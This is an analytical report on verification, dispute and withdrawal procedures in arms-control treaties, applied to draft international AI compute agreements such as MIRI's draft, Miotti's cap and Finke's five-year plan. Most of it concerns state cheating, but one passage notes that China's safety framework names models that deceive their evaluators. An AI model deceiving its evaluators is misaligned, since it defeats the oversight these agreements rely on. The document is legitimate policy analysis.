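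Chayes and Chayes treat states' general tendency to comply with treaties as a working assumption, which they chose because it helps people design better treaties. They do not claim to have proved it, since in their view nobody can measure how well states comply overall. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a score.

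Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but thought it proved little, because governments choose which treaties to sign and may mostly sign those that ask little of them. They imagine a school-board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both play few wrong notes, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

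Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. If B would have built 105 missiles anyway, a limit of 100 is shallow, and B will probably respect it even if nobody threatens to respond to a violation. A limit of 20 would be deep, and B would gain much more by breaking it.

In one example, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the gain from cooperating. The cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, so matching the violation may not be enough.

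The argument has some support from arms control. According to the political scientist Dai, the same study showed that fear of punishment helped sustain some American-Soviet agreements, although the treaties had no formal enforcement provisions.

Each explanation fits some disputes better than others. Talks mostly resolved the American and Soviet questions about silos and shelters in the 1970s. They didn't resolve the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and Russia's forbidden missile, because each government knew what it was building and wanted to keep it. When A first photographs the shed, it doesn't know which kind of dispute it has. Asking B to explain is an easy way to find out, because if the shed holds tractors, B can usually show them. A refusal is harder to interpret, since B might be hiding a lawful secret.

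### What has to follow detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the government's arms-control agency, thought the debate of his time concentrated too much on catching cheaters. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gains from cheating. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts revisited in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001).

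Iklé doubted that a violator would face severe consequences. He argued that people around the world soon forget a violation, and that the injured government may not want to jeopardise other plans over something it can no longer undo. International organisations can help keep up the pressure, but the violator can also exploit their weaknesses.

Iklé also distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. Suppose A discovers that B has 130 missiles instead of 100, and builds 30 more. That restores the balance, but B is no worse off than if they had never made an agreement, and it would have gained an advantage if A hadn't noticed. Iklé described the cheater's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To punish B, A might build 60 missiles. But A would have to pay for them and accept a greater risk of an arms race, so B will believe the threat only if A seems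 willing to do both.

This slightly understates what B could lose. If B values the limit on A's missiles, losing it would also be a penalty. A treaty that both sides badly want to keep can therefore deter violations without any further threat.

By 2001 some of this had improved. Roberts points to the many specialised bodies that governments had created to handle compliance, and to sanctions that target particular companies. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, thought sanctions had done much to get North Korean leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted.

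Other changes made it harder to respond to violations. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. Many allies had also come to distrust American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violation.

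Chayes and Chayes were more hopeful about detection. In a passage quoted by Downs and colleagues, they argue that a high chance of discovery deters a would-be cheater even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit of cheating. A simple calculation can help show how much deterrence better detection can provide without a penalty.

### A small model of cheating and leaving

The model below and all its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose B wants more missiles than the agreement allows. If it stays and complies, it gets a payoff of zero. Its other choices are worth:

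- **Secret cheating:** g(1/p + D) − L
- **Open exit:** E − cN

*g* is what B gains from each month of cheating, and *p* is the chance that A detects it in any given month, so A takes 1/p months on average to detect it. *D* is the number of months that notice, clarification and referral take before anyone responds, during which B keeps gaining. *L* is the penalty at the end.

For open exit, *E* is the value to B of being free of the limit, *N* is the notice period in months, and *c* is B's loss from each month of waiting.

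If g = 1, p = 0.1, D = 2, L = 6, E = 8 and c = 0.5, B can expect to cheat for ten months before A detects it, and for two more during the procedure. B gains 12 from cheating and loses 6 to the penalty, for a net gain of 6. Open exit is worth 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 with three months' notice, so B leaves openly. If the notice period is twelve months, open exit is worth only 8 − 6 = 2, so B cheats.

| Monthly chance of detection | Notice period | Value of cheating | Value of exit | B's best choice |
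|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 6 | 6.5 | Leave |
| 10% | 12 months | 6 | 2 | Cheat |
| 25% | 3 months | 0 | 6.5 | Leave |
| 25% | 12 months | 0 | 2 | Leave |

If A has a 10 per cent chance of detecting cheating each month, any notice period longer than four months makes cheating the better choice. If the drafters insist on twelve months' notice, A's monthly chance of detection must be above one in six to deter cheating. A faster procedure would not be enough by itself, since cheating would still be worth 4 even if the response came as soon as A noticed.

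Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 25 per cent lowers the value of cheating by 6, as much as doubling the penalty, L, to 12 would. This supports Chayes and Chayes on the value of openness. But without any penalty, cheating would still be worth 6 at the higher rate of detection, which supports Iklé. An uncertain penalty also deters less. If B thinks there is only an even chance that the other parties will impose it, L falls from 6 to an expected 3, and cheating at the original 10 per cent detection rate is worth 9.

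B does not prefer to stay and comply in any of the four cases in the table. It would do so only if leaving and cheating were both worth less than zero, which would take more than 16 months' notice and a detection rate slightly above 25 per cent. If drafters only lengthen the notice period, B may stay but cheat with secret missiles.

Real governments face similar choices, but with much worse information. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, asks why a state would leave a treaty publicly if it could cheat in private and probably not get caught. One answer is that leaving is lawful, so the other parties cannot use the treaty's penalties for violations against a state that follows the exit rules. Leaving, or threatening to leave, can also give a government leverage to change the treaty. In the model, such benefits would raise E.

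The model leaves out several things that matter for arms control:

- Averages hide luck. At a 10 per cent monthly chance of detection, B has about an 8 per cent chance of cheating for two years without discovery. If it can finish its missiles in that time, a later discovery may be useless.
- Inspections can reduce B's gain as well as catch it, for instance by forcing it to keep extra missiles in pieces. An American technical report, *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), includes both effects in its framework.
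- B can cheat first and leave later. It might prepare in secret and give three months' notice once it is nearly ready. A longer notice period would then help A, especially if inspectors kept working during it.
- A might leave by mistake. The formulas describe only a party that wants more weapons, but a notice period also gives a frightened government time to discover that the shed holds tractors.

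The last two points are good reasons for a fairly long notice period, but only if the agreement also has inspections that are likely to find a violation.

### Ceasefires and joint commissions

Some of the most useful statistics on dispute committees come from research on ceasefires. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) uses hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that a peace will end at a given moment if it has lasted until then. The book tests whether a ceasefire's terms change that chance after controlling for factors such as how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how strong the two sides were.

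Fortna's book *Peace Time* (2018) reports that strong agreements "markedly lessen" the risk of another war. It argues that they do this by changing the incentives to fight, reducing uncertainty, and helping to prevent or control accidents. Demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers, and joint commissions to resolve disputes all affected how long peace lasted.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much a joint commission would achieve on its own. Ceasefires often combine several such measures. Korea, for example, has had a demilitarized zone as well as a commission, and American troops have stayed in the South. There have also been only a few dozen ceasefires between states since 1945, so any estimate for the commission alone is uncertain. The result supports including a commission in a larger package, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a commission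 would cut the risk of war by a particular percentage.

Fortna's studies also measure whether fighting resumed, not whether the parties kept their promises. By this measure, Korea counts as a success, despite new weapons on both sides and decades of accusations at Panmunjom. A commission that keeps border incidents from turning into wars is extremely valuable, but it may still be no help in finding hidden missiles.

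Research on civil wars offers more indirect support. Fontana (2020) repeated an influential study of power-sharing in peace settlements and found that commissions, which earlier work had overlooked, mattered in the long term. But rival groups within one country face different problems from states that can refuse entry to each other's inspectors.

### Exit clauses and recorded exits

The Continent of International Law project is the largest study of how drafters write exit clauses. It uses a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. According to the working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), one group of researchers identified the problems each agreement was meant to solve, and a separate group answered more than 500 questions about its design. This kept the first group's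 view of the problems from influencing the second group's reading of the clauses.

*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70 per cent of the agreements it examines have a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which excuses a party from some obligations while it remains a member. An agreement can have both. Only 13 agreements, or about 6 per cent, have neither clause and no end date. Koremenos argues that details such as notice periods keep states from using these clauses opportunistically.

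According to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Formal punishments are much rarer in security agreements than in economic or human rights agreements, almost half of which include them. Drafters of arms-control agreements therefore often provide for monitoring without agreeing in advance on how to respond to violations.

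The smaller study, Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), also examines what drafters wrote into 142 agreements. Its evidence cannot show whether a state that must give twelve months' notice is less likely to leave, or more likely to cheat, than one that must give three.

Koremenos partly answers this objection. Governments bargain hard over these provisions and fit them to the problem at hand, which they would have little reason to do if the provisions had no effect. That is decent evidence that negotiators believe notice periods matter, although negotiators can be wrong.

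#### Counting departures

Helfer used the records of the United Nations and other organisations to count 1,547 exits by states from multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2004. States ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, about 21 times for every exit. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average.

The departures were concentrated in a small number of treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member in this way. Helfer suggests that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members, who then leave as a group. Older treaties also lose members more often, and states had left 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

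These figures show that withdrawal is a normal part of treaty practice, but they are little help in judging whether arms-control procedures work. Many of the exits were administrative. For example, ratifying a revised labour convention can automatically end a state's membership of the old one. The count also leaves out two-party treaties, so it omits the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It usually doesn't record why a state left, so researchers cannot distinguish a hasty exit from one that followed years of talks.

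Helfer also excludes threats to leave and notices that states revoked before they took effect. This matters because a successful notice period would often lead a state to revoke its notice. The United States, for example, gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on international air travel because it wanted different rules on airlines' liability. It got those changes and revoked the notice before the exit took effect. Helfer's data do not distinguish this case from a year in which nothing happened.

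Helfer suggests that banning withdrawal entirely may not be the best way to promote cooperation. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's rules provided for withdrawal. They all returned within a few years. The organisations described them as having been temporarily inactive, and the returning states accepted this, often paying part of the dues they had missed. These cases also show that being vague about a state's status can make its return easier, but in arms control a long absence without inspections is seldom acceptable.

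#### What leaving does to a state's reputation

Fear of damaging its reputation could discourage a state from leaving hastily, even if the treaty sets no penalty. Helfer argues that a state will usually suffer little reputational harm if it rarely withdraws, follows the rules and explains itself. Leaving a major treaty may do more lasting harm than breaking a single obligation, because the state publicly gives up a whole set of promises.

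The arms-control record gives only weak support for that second possibility. Ahlström found that neither the United States nor North Korea had suffered for leaving its treaty. But other consequences can take longer to appear or be hard to trace. A partner might, for example, ask for more inspections in the next agreement or decline to negotiate. A drafter should not rely on reputation alone to keep a government from leaving.

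### Why the numbers may mislead

Parties that already intend to comply may be the ones most willing to accept strong procedures. If so, comparing agreements with strong and weak procedures would overstate the procedures' effect, because some of the difference in compliance would come from the parties' existing intentions. This selection problem affects every study of existing treaties.

Fortna responds to the objection by checking where strong ceasefires occur. States usually put more effort into keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep. A simple comparison would therefore make strong agreements look less effective than they are, because they are used in the most dangerous cases. This is a good reply for ceasefires, but it deals less well with private intentions, since two governments that have secretly had enough of fighting may sign a strong agreement and also keep the peace.

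The reply may not carry over to arms control either. After a bloody war, both armies can see why they need peacekeepers, but a government planning to cheat on a missile limit has a strong reason to negotiate against inspections. The most dangerous cases could then have the weakest procedures, or no treaty at all.

Undiscovered violations also make it hard to judge deterrence from the official record. Suppose 10 out of 100 parties cheat under a treaty with poor inspections, and the others catch 3 of them. Under a second treaty with good inspections, 5 out of 100 cheat and the others catch 4. The official record would list more violations under the second treaty, although half as many parties cheated.

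Large violations have gone unconfirmed for years. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the twenty years after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Roberts describes how the United States, Britain and Russia set up a special process to deal with the programme after it was revealed. The discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s also led the IAEA's members to strengthen inspections. In 1985, a count of confirmed violations would have given a far too optimistic picture of compliance with these treaties.

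Chayes and Chayes never claimed to have measured compliance, so the good record most treaties appear to have cannot confirm their theory. Downs and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because nobody can observe how many missiles B would have built without a treaty. They admit their estimates of a treaty's depth are crude.

Finally, there are very few arms-control withdrawals to study, and they differ in almost every respect. Nobody can estimate the effect of an extra six months' notice from cases as different as North Korea's and Finland's.

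The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* compares four cases: Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. Deterrence had already failed in all four. Such cases can show how a particular response worked, which can help governments respond better to a known violation, but they cannot show how often the threat of a response prevented one.

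There is moderately good evidence that committees help stop incidents from restarting a war. The evidence that notice periods prevent hasty exit is much weaker, and rests mainly on arguments about incentives and a few cases in which parties revoked their notices. The strongest conclusion about secret cheating is that neither inspections nor a credible response deters it without the other.

### Signs that a procedure is working

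An observer can still judge a particular procedure by watching how the parties use it. Several signs are useful, though governments can fake some of them:

- **The accused party gives an answer that others can check.** A set of coordinates or an open door counts for more than a long denial, such as Russia's reply about the Navalny poisoning.
- **The disputed conduct changes.** If B stops moving crates into the shed after A complains, the notice may have worked. B may also have finished, so A should try to find out what B had achieved by then.
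- **Both sides raise small questions.** This suggests that they trust the procedure enough to use it before a crisis. Complete silence is ambiguous, as with the unused challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- **The accuser drops mistaken charges.** If A keeps repeating its claim after inspectors find tractors, it probably wants something other than compliance.
- **A response follows on time, and ends when the violation does.** If the parties keep extending their deadlines, a violator will learn to wait.
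- **A departing state keeps complying during its notice period.** It should still admit inspectors, and ideally say what would persuade it to stay.

When a response fails, the reason may lie outside the procedure. In comparing cases, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) asks, among other things, whether the violator cared more about the outcome than the states trying to stop it, what the violator did to fend off or withstand the response, and whether inducements and penalties worked better together than separately. For example, if B thinks its survival depends on 30 extra missiles, a faster committee will not change its mind, but a guarantee against the third state that threatens it might.

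The most revealing comparison is between the time from first suspicion to an effective response and the time the violator needs to finish. The Soviet Union gave up its Krasnoyarsk radar before completing it, but Russia had reportedly deployed its banned missile about two years before the United States set a deadline for destroying it.

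## What draft AI agreements say about violation and withdrawal

As of early December 2026, no international agreement caps the computing power countries may use to train AI or restricts the release of powerful models. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to discuss AI's risks and to alert each other to serious incidents. Detailed rules on violation and withdrawal exist only in researchers' proposals.

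### The American-Chinese talks

After 12 hours of talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a standing dialogue on AI. Bessent wanted an "incident line" between the governments. The next step would be shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

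At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create the channel. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House gave no start date and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

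On 10 November Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

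According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how their understanding on military AI would work. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

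An incident line could help a government ask about an alarming event before it assumes the worst. But the two countries have not agreed on any limit that either could violate, and either could stop answering the line without giving notice.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and other American executives argued that companies may need to pace their work if models advance faster than safeguards. Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to training, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. His proposal would be national regulation, but the evaluators could also collect evidence for an international agreement. China's safety framework names similar dangers, including models that deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance.

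### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an early draft treaty that would ban developing or using AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a unit of computing work. The draft is therefore both a compute agreement, which limits computing power, and a deployment agreement, which limits how people use trained models.

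A government that suspected someone of building a highly dangerous system would have to report it to the UN Security Council. National leaders would also have a hotline. If parties disagreed about the treaty, they would consult each other and try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

The disputes article sets no deadline for an answer and creates no committee to hear a case. The parties would later negotiate an enforcement agency and access for independent evaluators. If the United States accused China, the complaint would go to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

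Miotti's emergency plans are more practical and would require each government to show in regular tests that it could quickly stop a training run or cut off access to a model. The other parties could learn a lot from watching those tests, because a government can keep few of its commitments if it cannot stop its own companies.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The draft is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

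The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared facility. People could keep using existing models. An Executive Council would govern by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day.

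Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They suggest starting with joint declarations and secure channels between officials, then moving to advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of verification. The American-Chinese incident line would fit among the early steps.

Four articles cover violation and withdrawal:

| Article | Main rule | Precedent the authors cite | What is new |
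|---|---|---|---|
| X: challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours of the Council's approval | Chemical Weapons Convention | The Council must approve by consensus |
| XI: disputes | Acknowledgement within 36 hours and clarification within 5 days, then the Council | Chemical Weapons Convention | A deadline half as long, and a Council that can make a state give up AI hardware |
| XII: protective actions | A party may sabotage, seize or destroy hardware to stop superintelligence | UN Charter, and past action against Iraq and Iran | Parties promise in advance not to retaliate |
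| XV: withdrawal | Unlimited duration, with 12 months' notice | Chemical Weapons Convention, Outer Space Treaty, and UN sanctions on North Korea | The departing state gives up its AI chips |

#### Asking for an explanation

Suppose the United States suspects that a Chinese aluminium smelter is hiding a data centre because it uses an unusual amount of electricity. Under Article XI, the United States notifies China, the Council and the head of the technical body at the same time. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours, so the United States soon knows whether China is preparing an answer or ignoring it. China's explanation is due within five days.

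The authors think even five days may be too long, and by their figures 10,000 H100s could reach the training limit in 1.2 days. The larger problem is that Article XI sets no date by which the Council must decide. After the five days, the Council can still ask for more documents or hold closed technical sessions. The authors hope the procedure will be fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, but governments may not wait if the ruling has no deadline.

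The article also does not require the accuser to identify the obligation allegedly violated, show evidence or state a remedy, so a vague accusation would be enough to start the time limit.

MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator. It could fill that role in a dispute between two parties outside the Council, but in this dispute the Council would consist of the accuser and the accused.

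#### Inspecting the United States or China

If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can request a challenge inspection of the smelter. Article X requires the Council to approve the inspection by consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused party from the vote, so China can block it. Blocking it would not violate the agreement, because the duty to open the site begins only when the Council calls for the inspection. If China agreed to the inspection, it would also have to approve the inspectors. The United States and China could, however, jointly order an inspection of any other party.

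MIRI's draft agreement cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. The draft keeps the short-notice inspections but drops the voting rule that protects them from a veto.

The draft has other ways to catch cheating. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility and approve any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. Each country also runs its own intelligence effort, and the technical body must give both countries everything it learns. Whistleblowers and their families can get asylum.

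These measures would make it hard to cheat at a declared data centre but would be less useful at the undeclared smelter. A satellite can measure the smelter's heat and a whistleblower can describe what is inside, but the United States may still need to send someone in.

The draft already allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. A revision could let the United States and China each order a few of these without the other's consent. Both militaries would strongly object, but the cap and the rules on protecting secrets would limit what they had to reveal.

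#### Using force without a vote

If China blocks the inspection, the United States can invoke Article XII. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" that are necessary and proportionate. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Unless the matter is urgent, the party should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

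The United States would need China's vote to inspect the smelter but could bomb it without that vote. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could probably block a finding against itself.

A small violation could also be grounds for using force. Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. That would include a secret training run the size of the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

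Scher and colleagues reply that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They think stating it openly strengthens deterrence and lets the drafters set limits on it. They also point out that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. But under Article XII, each party would also promise not to retaliate for a measured attack on its own territory, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise.

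The precedents provide little support, because neither Iraq nor Iran had agreed in advance to accept an attack. The argument also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many governments would probably reject this reading, because a training run is not an armed attack.

Article XII would be better if it required a party to request an inspection before using force, except in an emergency. The accused party would then have a strong reason to admit inspectors, and a mistaken accuser could discover before attacking that the suspected site was, for example, an aluminium smelter.

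#### Leaving without the chips

Article XV contains a supreme-interests clause and requires a withdrawing state to give the technical body 12 months' notice. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it does not require the state to identify the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw.

During those 12 months, the state must help the others certify that it cannot develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place outside its territory that the Council approves, or permanently disable them. An earlier version, Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It*, put a central agency in charge of this process. The later draft also gives the Council's members a role, so American and Chinese officials could supervise the process directly.

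A state that withdraws remains subject to Protective Actions if credible evidence suggests it is trying to build superintelligence. The paper supports this rule by citing the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, so they are weak support for letting a single government attack a former member.

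MIRI acknowledges that its chip rule goes beyond what it readily found in past withdrawal clauses. The nearest idea in nuclear policy is the proposal that a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty should return equipment it received from others. MIRI's rule would also cover chips the state designed and made itself.

A state would have a legal right to leave, since nobody could reject its notice, and leaving would end the Council's authority over its research. But the right would be useless in the emergency that a supreme-interests clause is supposed to cover. If a country outside the agreement started building superintelligence and a member decided it had to leave to compete, the member would have to spend a year giving up its chips and would then be further behind than when it started.

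MIRI's rules probably make open exit worth less than zero in the simple model of cheating and leaving. This would discourage lawful withdrawals, but a government that badly wanted more computing power could still cheat in secret. The agreement would then depend heavily on catching cheaters, but its two most powerful members could block the inspections most likely to catch them.

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement needs barriers to exit because one country's departure could lead others to leave and join a race. MIRI adds that departing states would be unusually dangerous because members would probably hold most of the world's AI hardware.

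One member of the drafting team, who had little confidence in the specific terms, told a critic that they had no particular expertise in withdrawal and that the terms would need a lot of negotiation. The member doubted that many states would want to leave, because governments would sign only if some world leaders were already very worried about superintelligence, and a state outside the agreement would either have trouble getting chips or risk having its AI work disrupted.

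This is a good answer for a small country that buys its chips abroad, but it is less convincing for the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, or for China, which is trying to build its own supply chain. It also depends on leaders staying worried. A new government that thought the danger was exaggerated would be the most likely to leave, and it might refuse to hand over its chips. The remaining members would then have to accept the refusal or consider attacking a major power.

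Article XV could also make it harder for a state to change its mind, because it does not set the order of the steps within the 12 months. A state might destroy its chips in the second month and regret it in the sixth. It would be better to switch off and seal the chips first, and to remove or destroy them only near the end.

### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke also starts from a cap on training, but assumes less control over other countries. In this scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, a few states with smaller AI industries have not, and no party can remotely shut down another's chips. The signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations.

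Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The cap in Finke's plan lapses unless the parties agree to keep it, so one dissatisfied government might be able to end it by withholding its agreement. MIRI's agreement continues indefinitely, and the Council must agree to any amendment, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place for decades by blocking changes. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems too unlikely, agreement among a chosen group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase.

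#### Where the four months come from

A party to Finke's agreement could withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke derives the period from a race with a country outside the agreement:

1. A non-signatory that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, and starts building a data centre for them.
2. A signatory sees the threat and gives notice.
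3. The signatory needs to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead.
4. The notice period should therefore be no longer than the time it takes to build the data centre.

According to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one takes 12 months. Finke uses the shorter time to be safe. The longer one would have led to the same notice period as MIRI's.

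The calculation works only if the signatory notices the construction at once. If its satellites find the site after two months, the rival will finish two months before the signatory is free. Finke warns that construction may also get faster. He adds that the reasoning assumes signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent a rival's growth. If they could track chips around the world, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period.

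Finke also compares the result with the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so it would be shorter than most but not unusual. The comparison does not establish that four months would be safe, because the sample covers many kinds of treaty, and few of them had to deal with a member that might gain a decisive advantage within months of leaving.

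Four months would also give the remaining parties little time to react if the departing state were itself the danger. That state could keep all its data centres and start a prohibited training run the day its obligations ended. MIRI's draft handles that threat better, but leaves a departing state defenceless against an outsider. The case for a quick exit is much weaker if the agreement can keep chips away from non-members.

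Finke accepts this, and would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI. The paper cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties. But the naval treaty barred exit only during its minimum term, and Japan's notice ended it as soon as that term expired. The naval treaty is therefore better evidence for a fixed term without early exit than for a permanent agreement that nobody may leave.

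### Chips that need a licence to run

The parties could also design AI chips to make withdrawal harder. Scher and colleagues describe a system in which every new AI chip has a hardware lock and keeps working only if several parties approve its licence. If a country left the agreement, the others could stop approving its licences and its chips would shut down.

Suppose A and B adopt this system with licences that last 60 days. If B leaves, A refuses to renew B's licences, and B's chips stop working within 60 days. A does not need a Council vote, inspectors or bombers to do this. As with the reversed vote in the Iran deal, the penalty takes effect by default.

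Scher and colleagues mention two alternatives. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or the parties could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. Scher and colleagues included neither in their draft because they wanted to keep deterrence to a minimum.

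Licences are safer than permanent switches because A can renew them if it has made a mistake. They still give A a lot of power over B. If A misreads a satellite photograph, B's hospitals and banks could lose their AI systems. A might also threaten to withhold licences during a trade dispute. The agreement could reduce these risks by making renewal automatic unless B has given notice of withdrawal or refused an inspection.

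The technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which estimated that the best hardware controls, which would need to withstand a capable state trying to cheat undetected, would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be available within months. Scher and colleagues think it could then take another one to two years to add the controls to existing chips, provided that the parties already know where those chips are. Any hidden chips would lack the controls, so the parties would still need inspectors to find them.

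## Setting the deadlines for a compute or deployment agreement

Suppose that A and B have settled their quarrel over missiles and now agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A later suspects that B has started a larger run. To stop it, A must detect the run, hear B's explanation and respond before the run passes the limit. Drafters therefore need to satisfy this rule:

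detection time + clarification time + response time < time the forbidden act takes

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies nearly the same rule to a country that secretly tries to overtake a rival during an agreed pause.

A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take a thousand Nvidia H100 chips about 29 days. Each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run would need 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

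That speed is a low estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the H100 a peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, about five times as fast. Training never reaches the peak, because chips sometimes wait for data and often use slower, more precise arithmetic. But the MIRI drafters' estimate of 1.2 days on 10,000 chips implies almost 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Drafters should plan for that higher speed, since a cheater can tune its software too.

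| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second | Time at 10¹⁵ a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 500 | 58 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours |

Very large clusters lose some time passing data between chips, so the last two rows are a little optimistic for the cheater.

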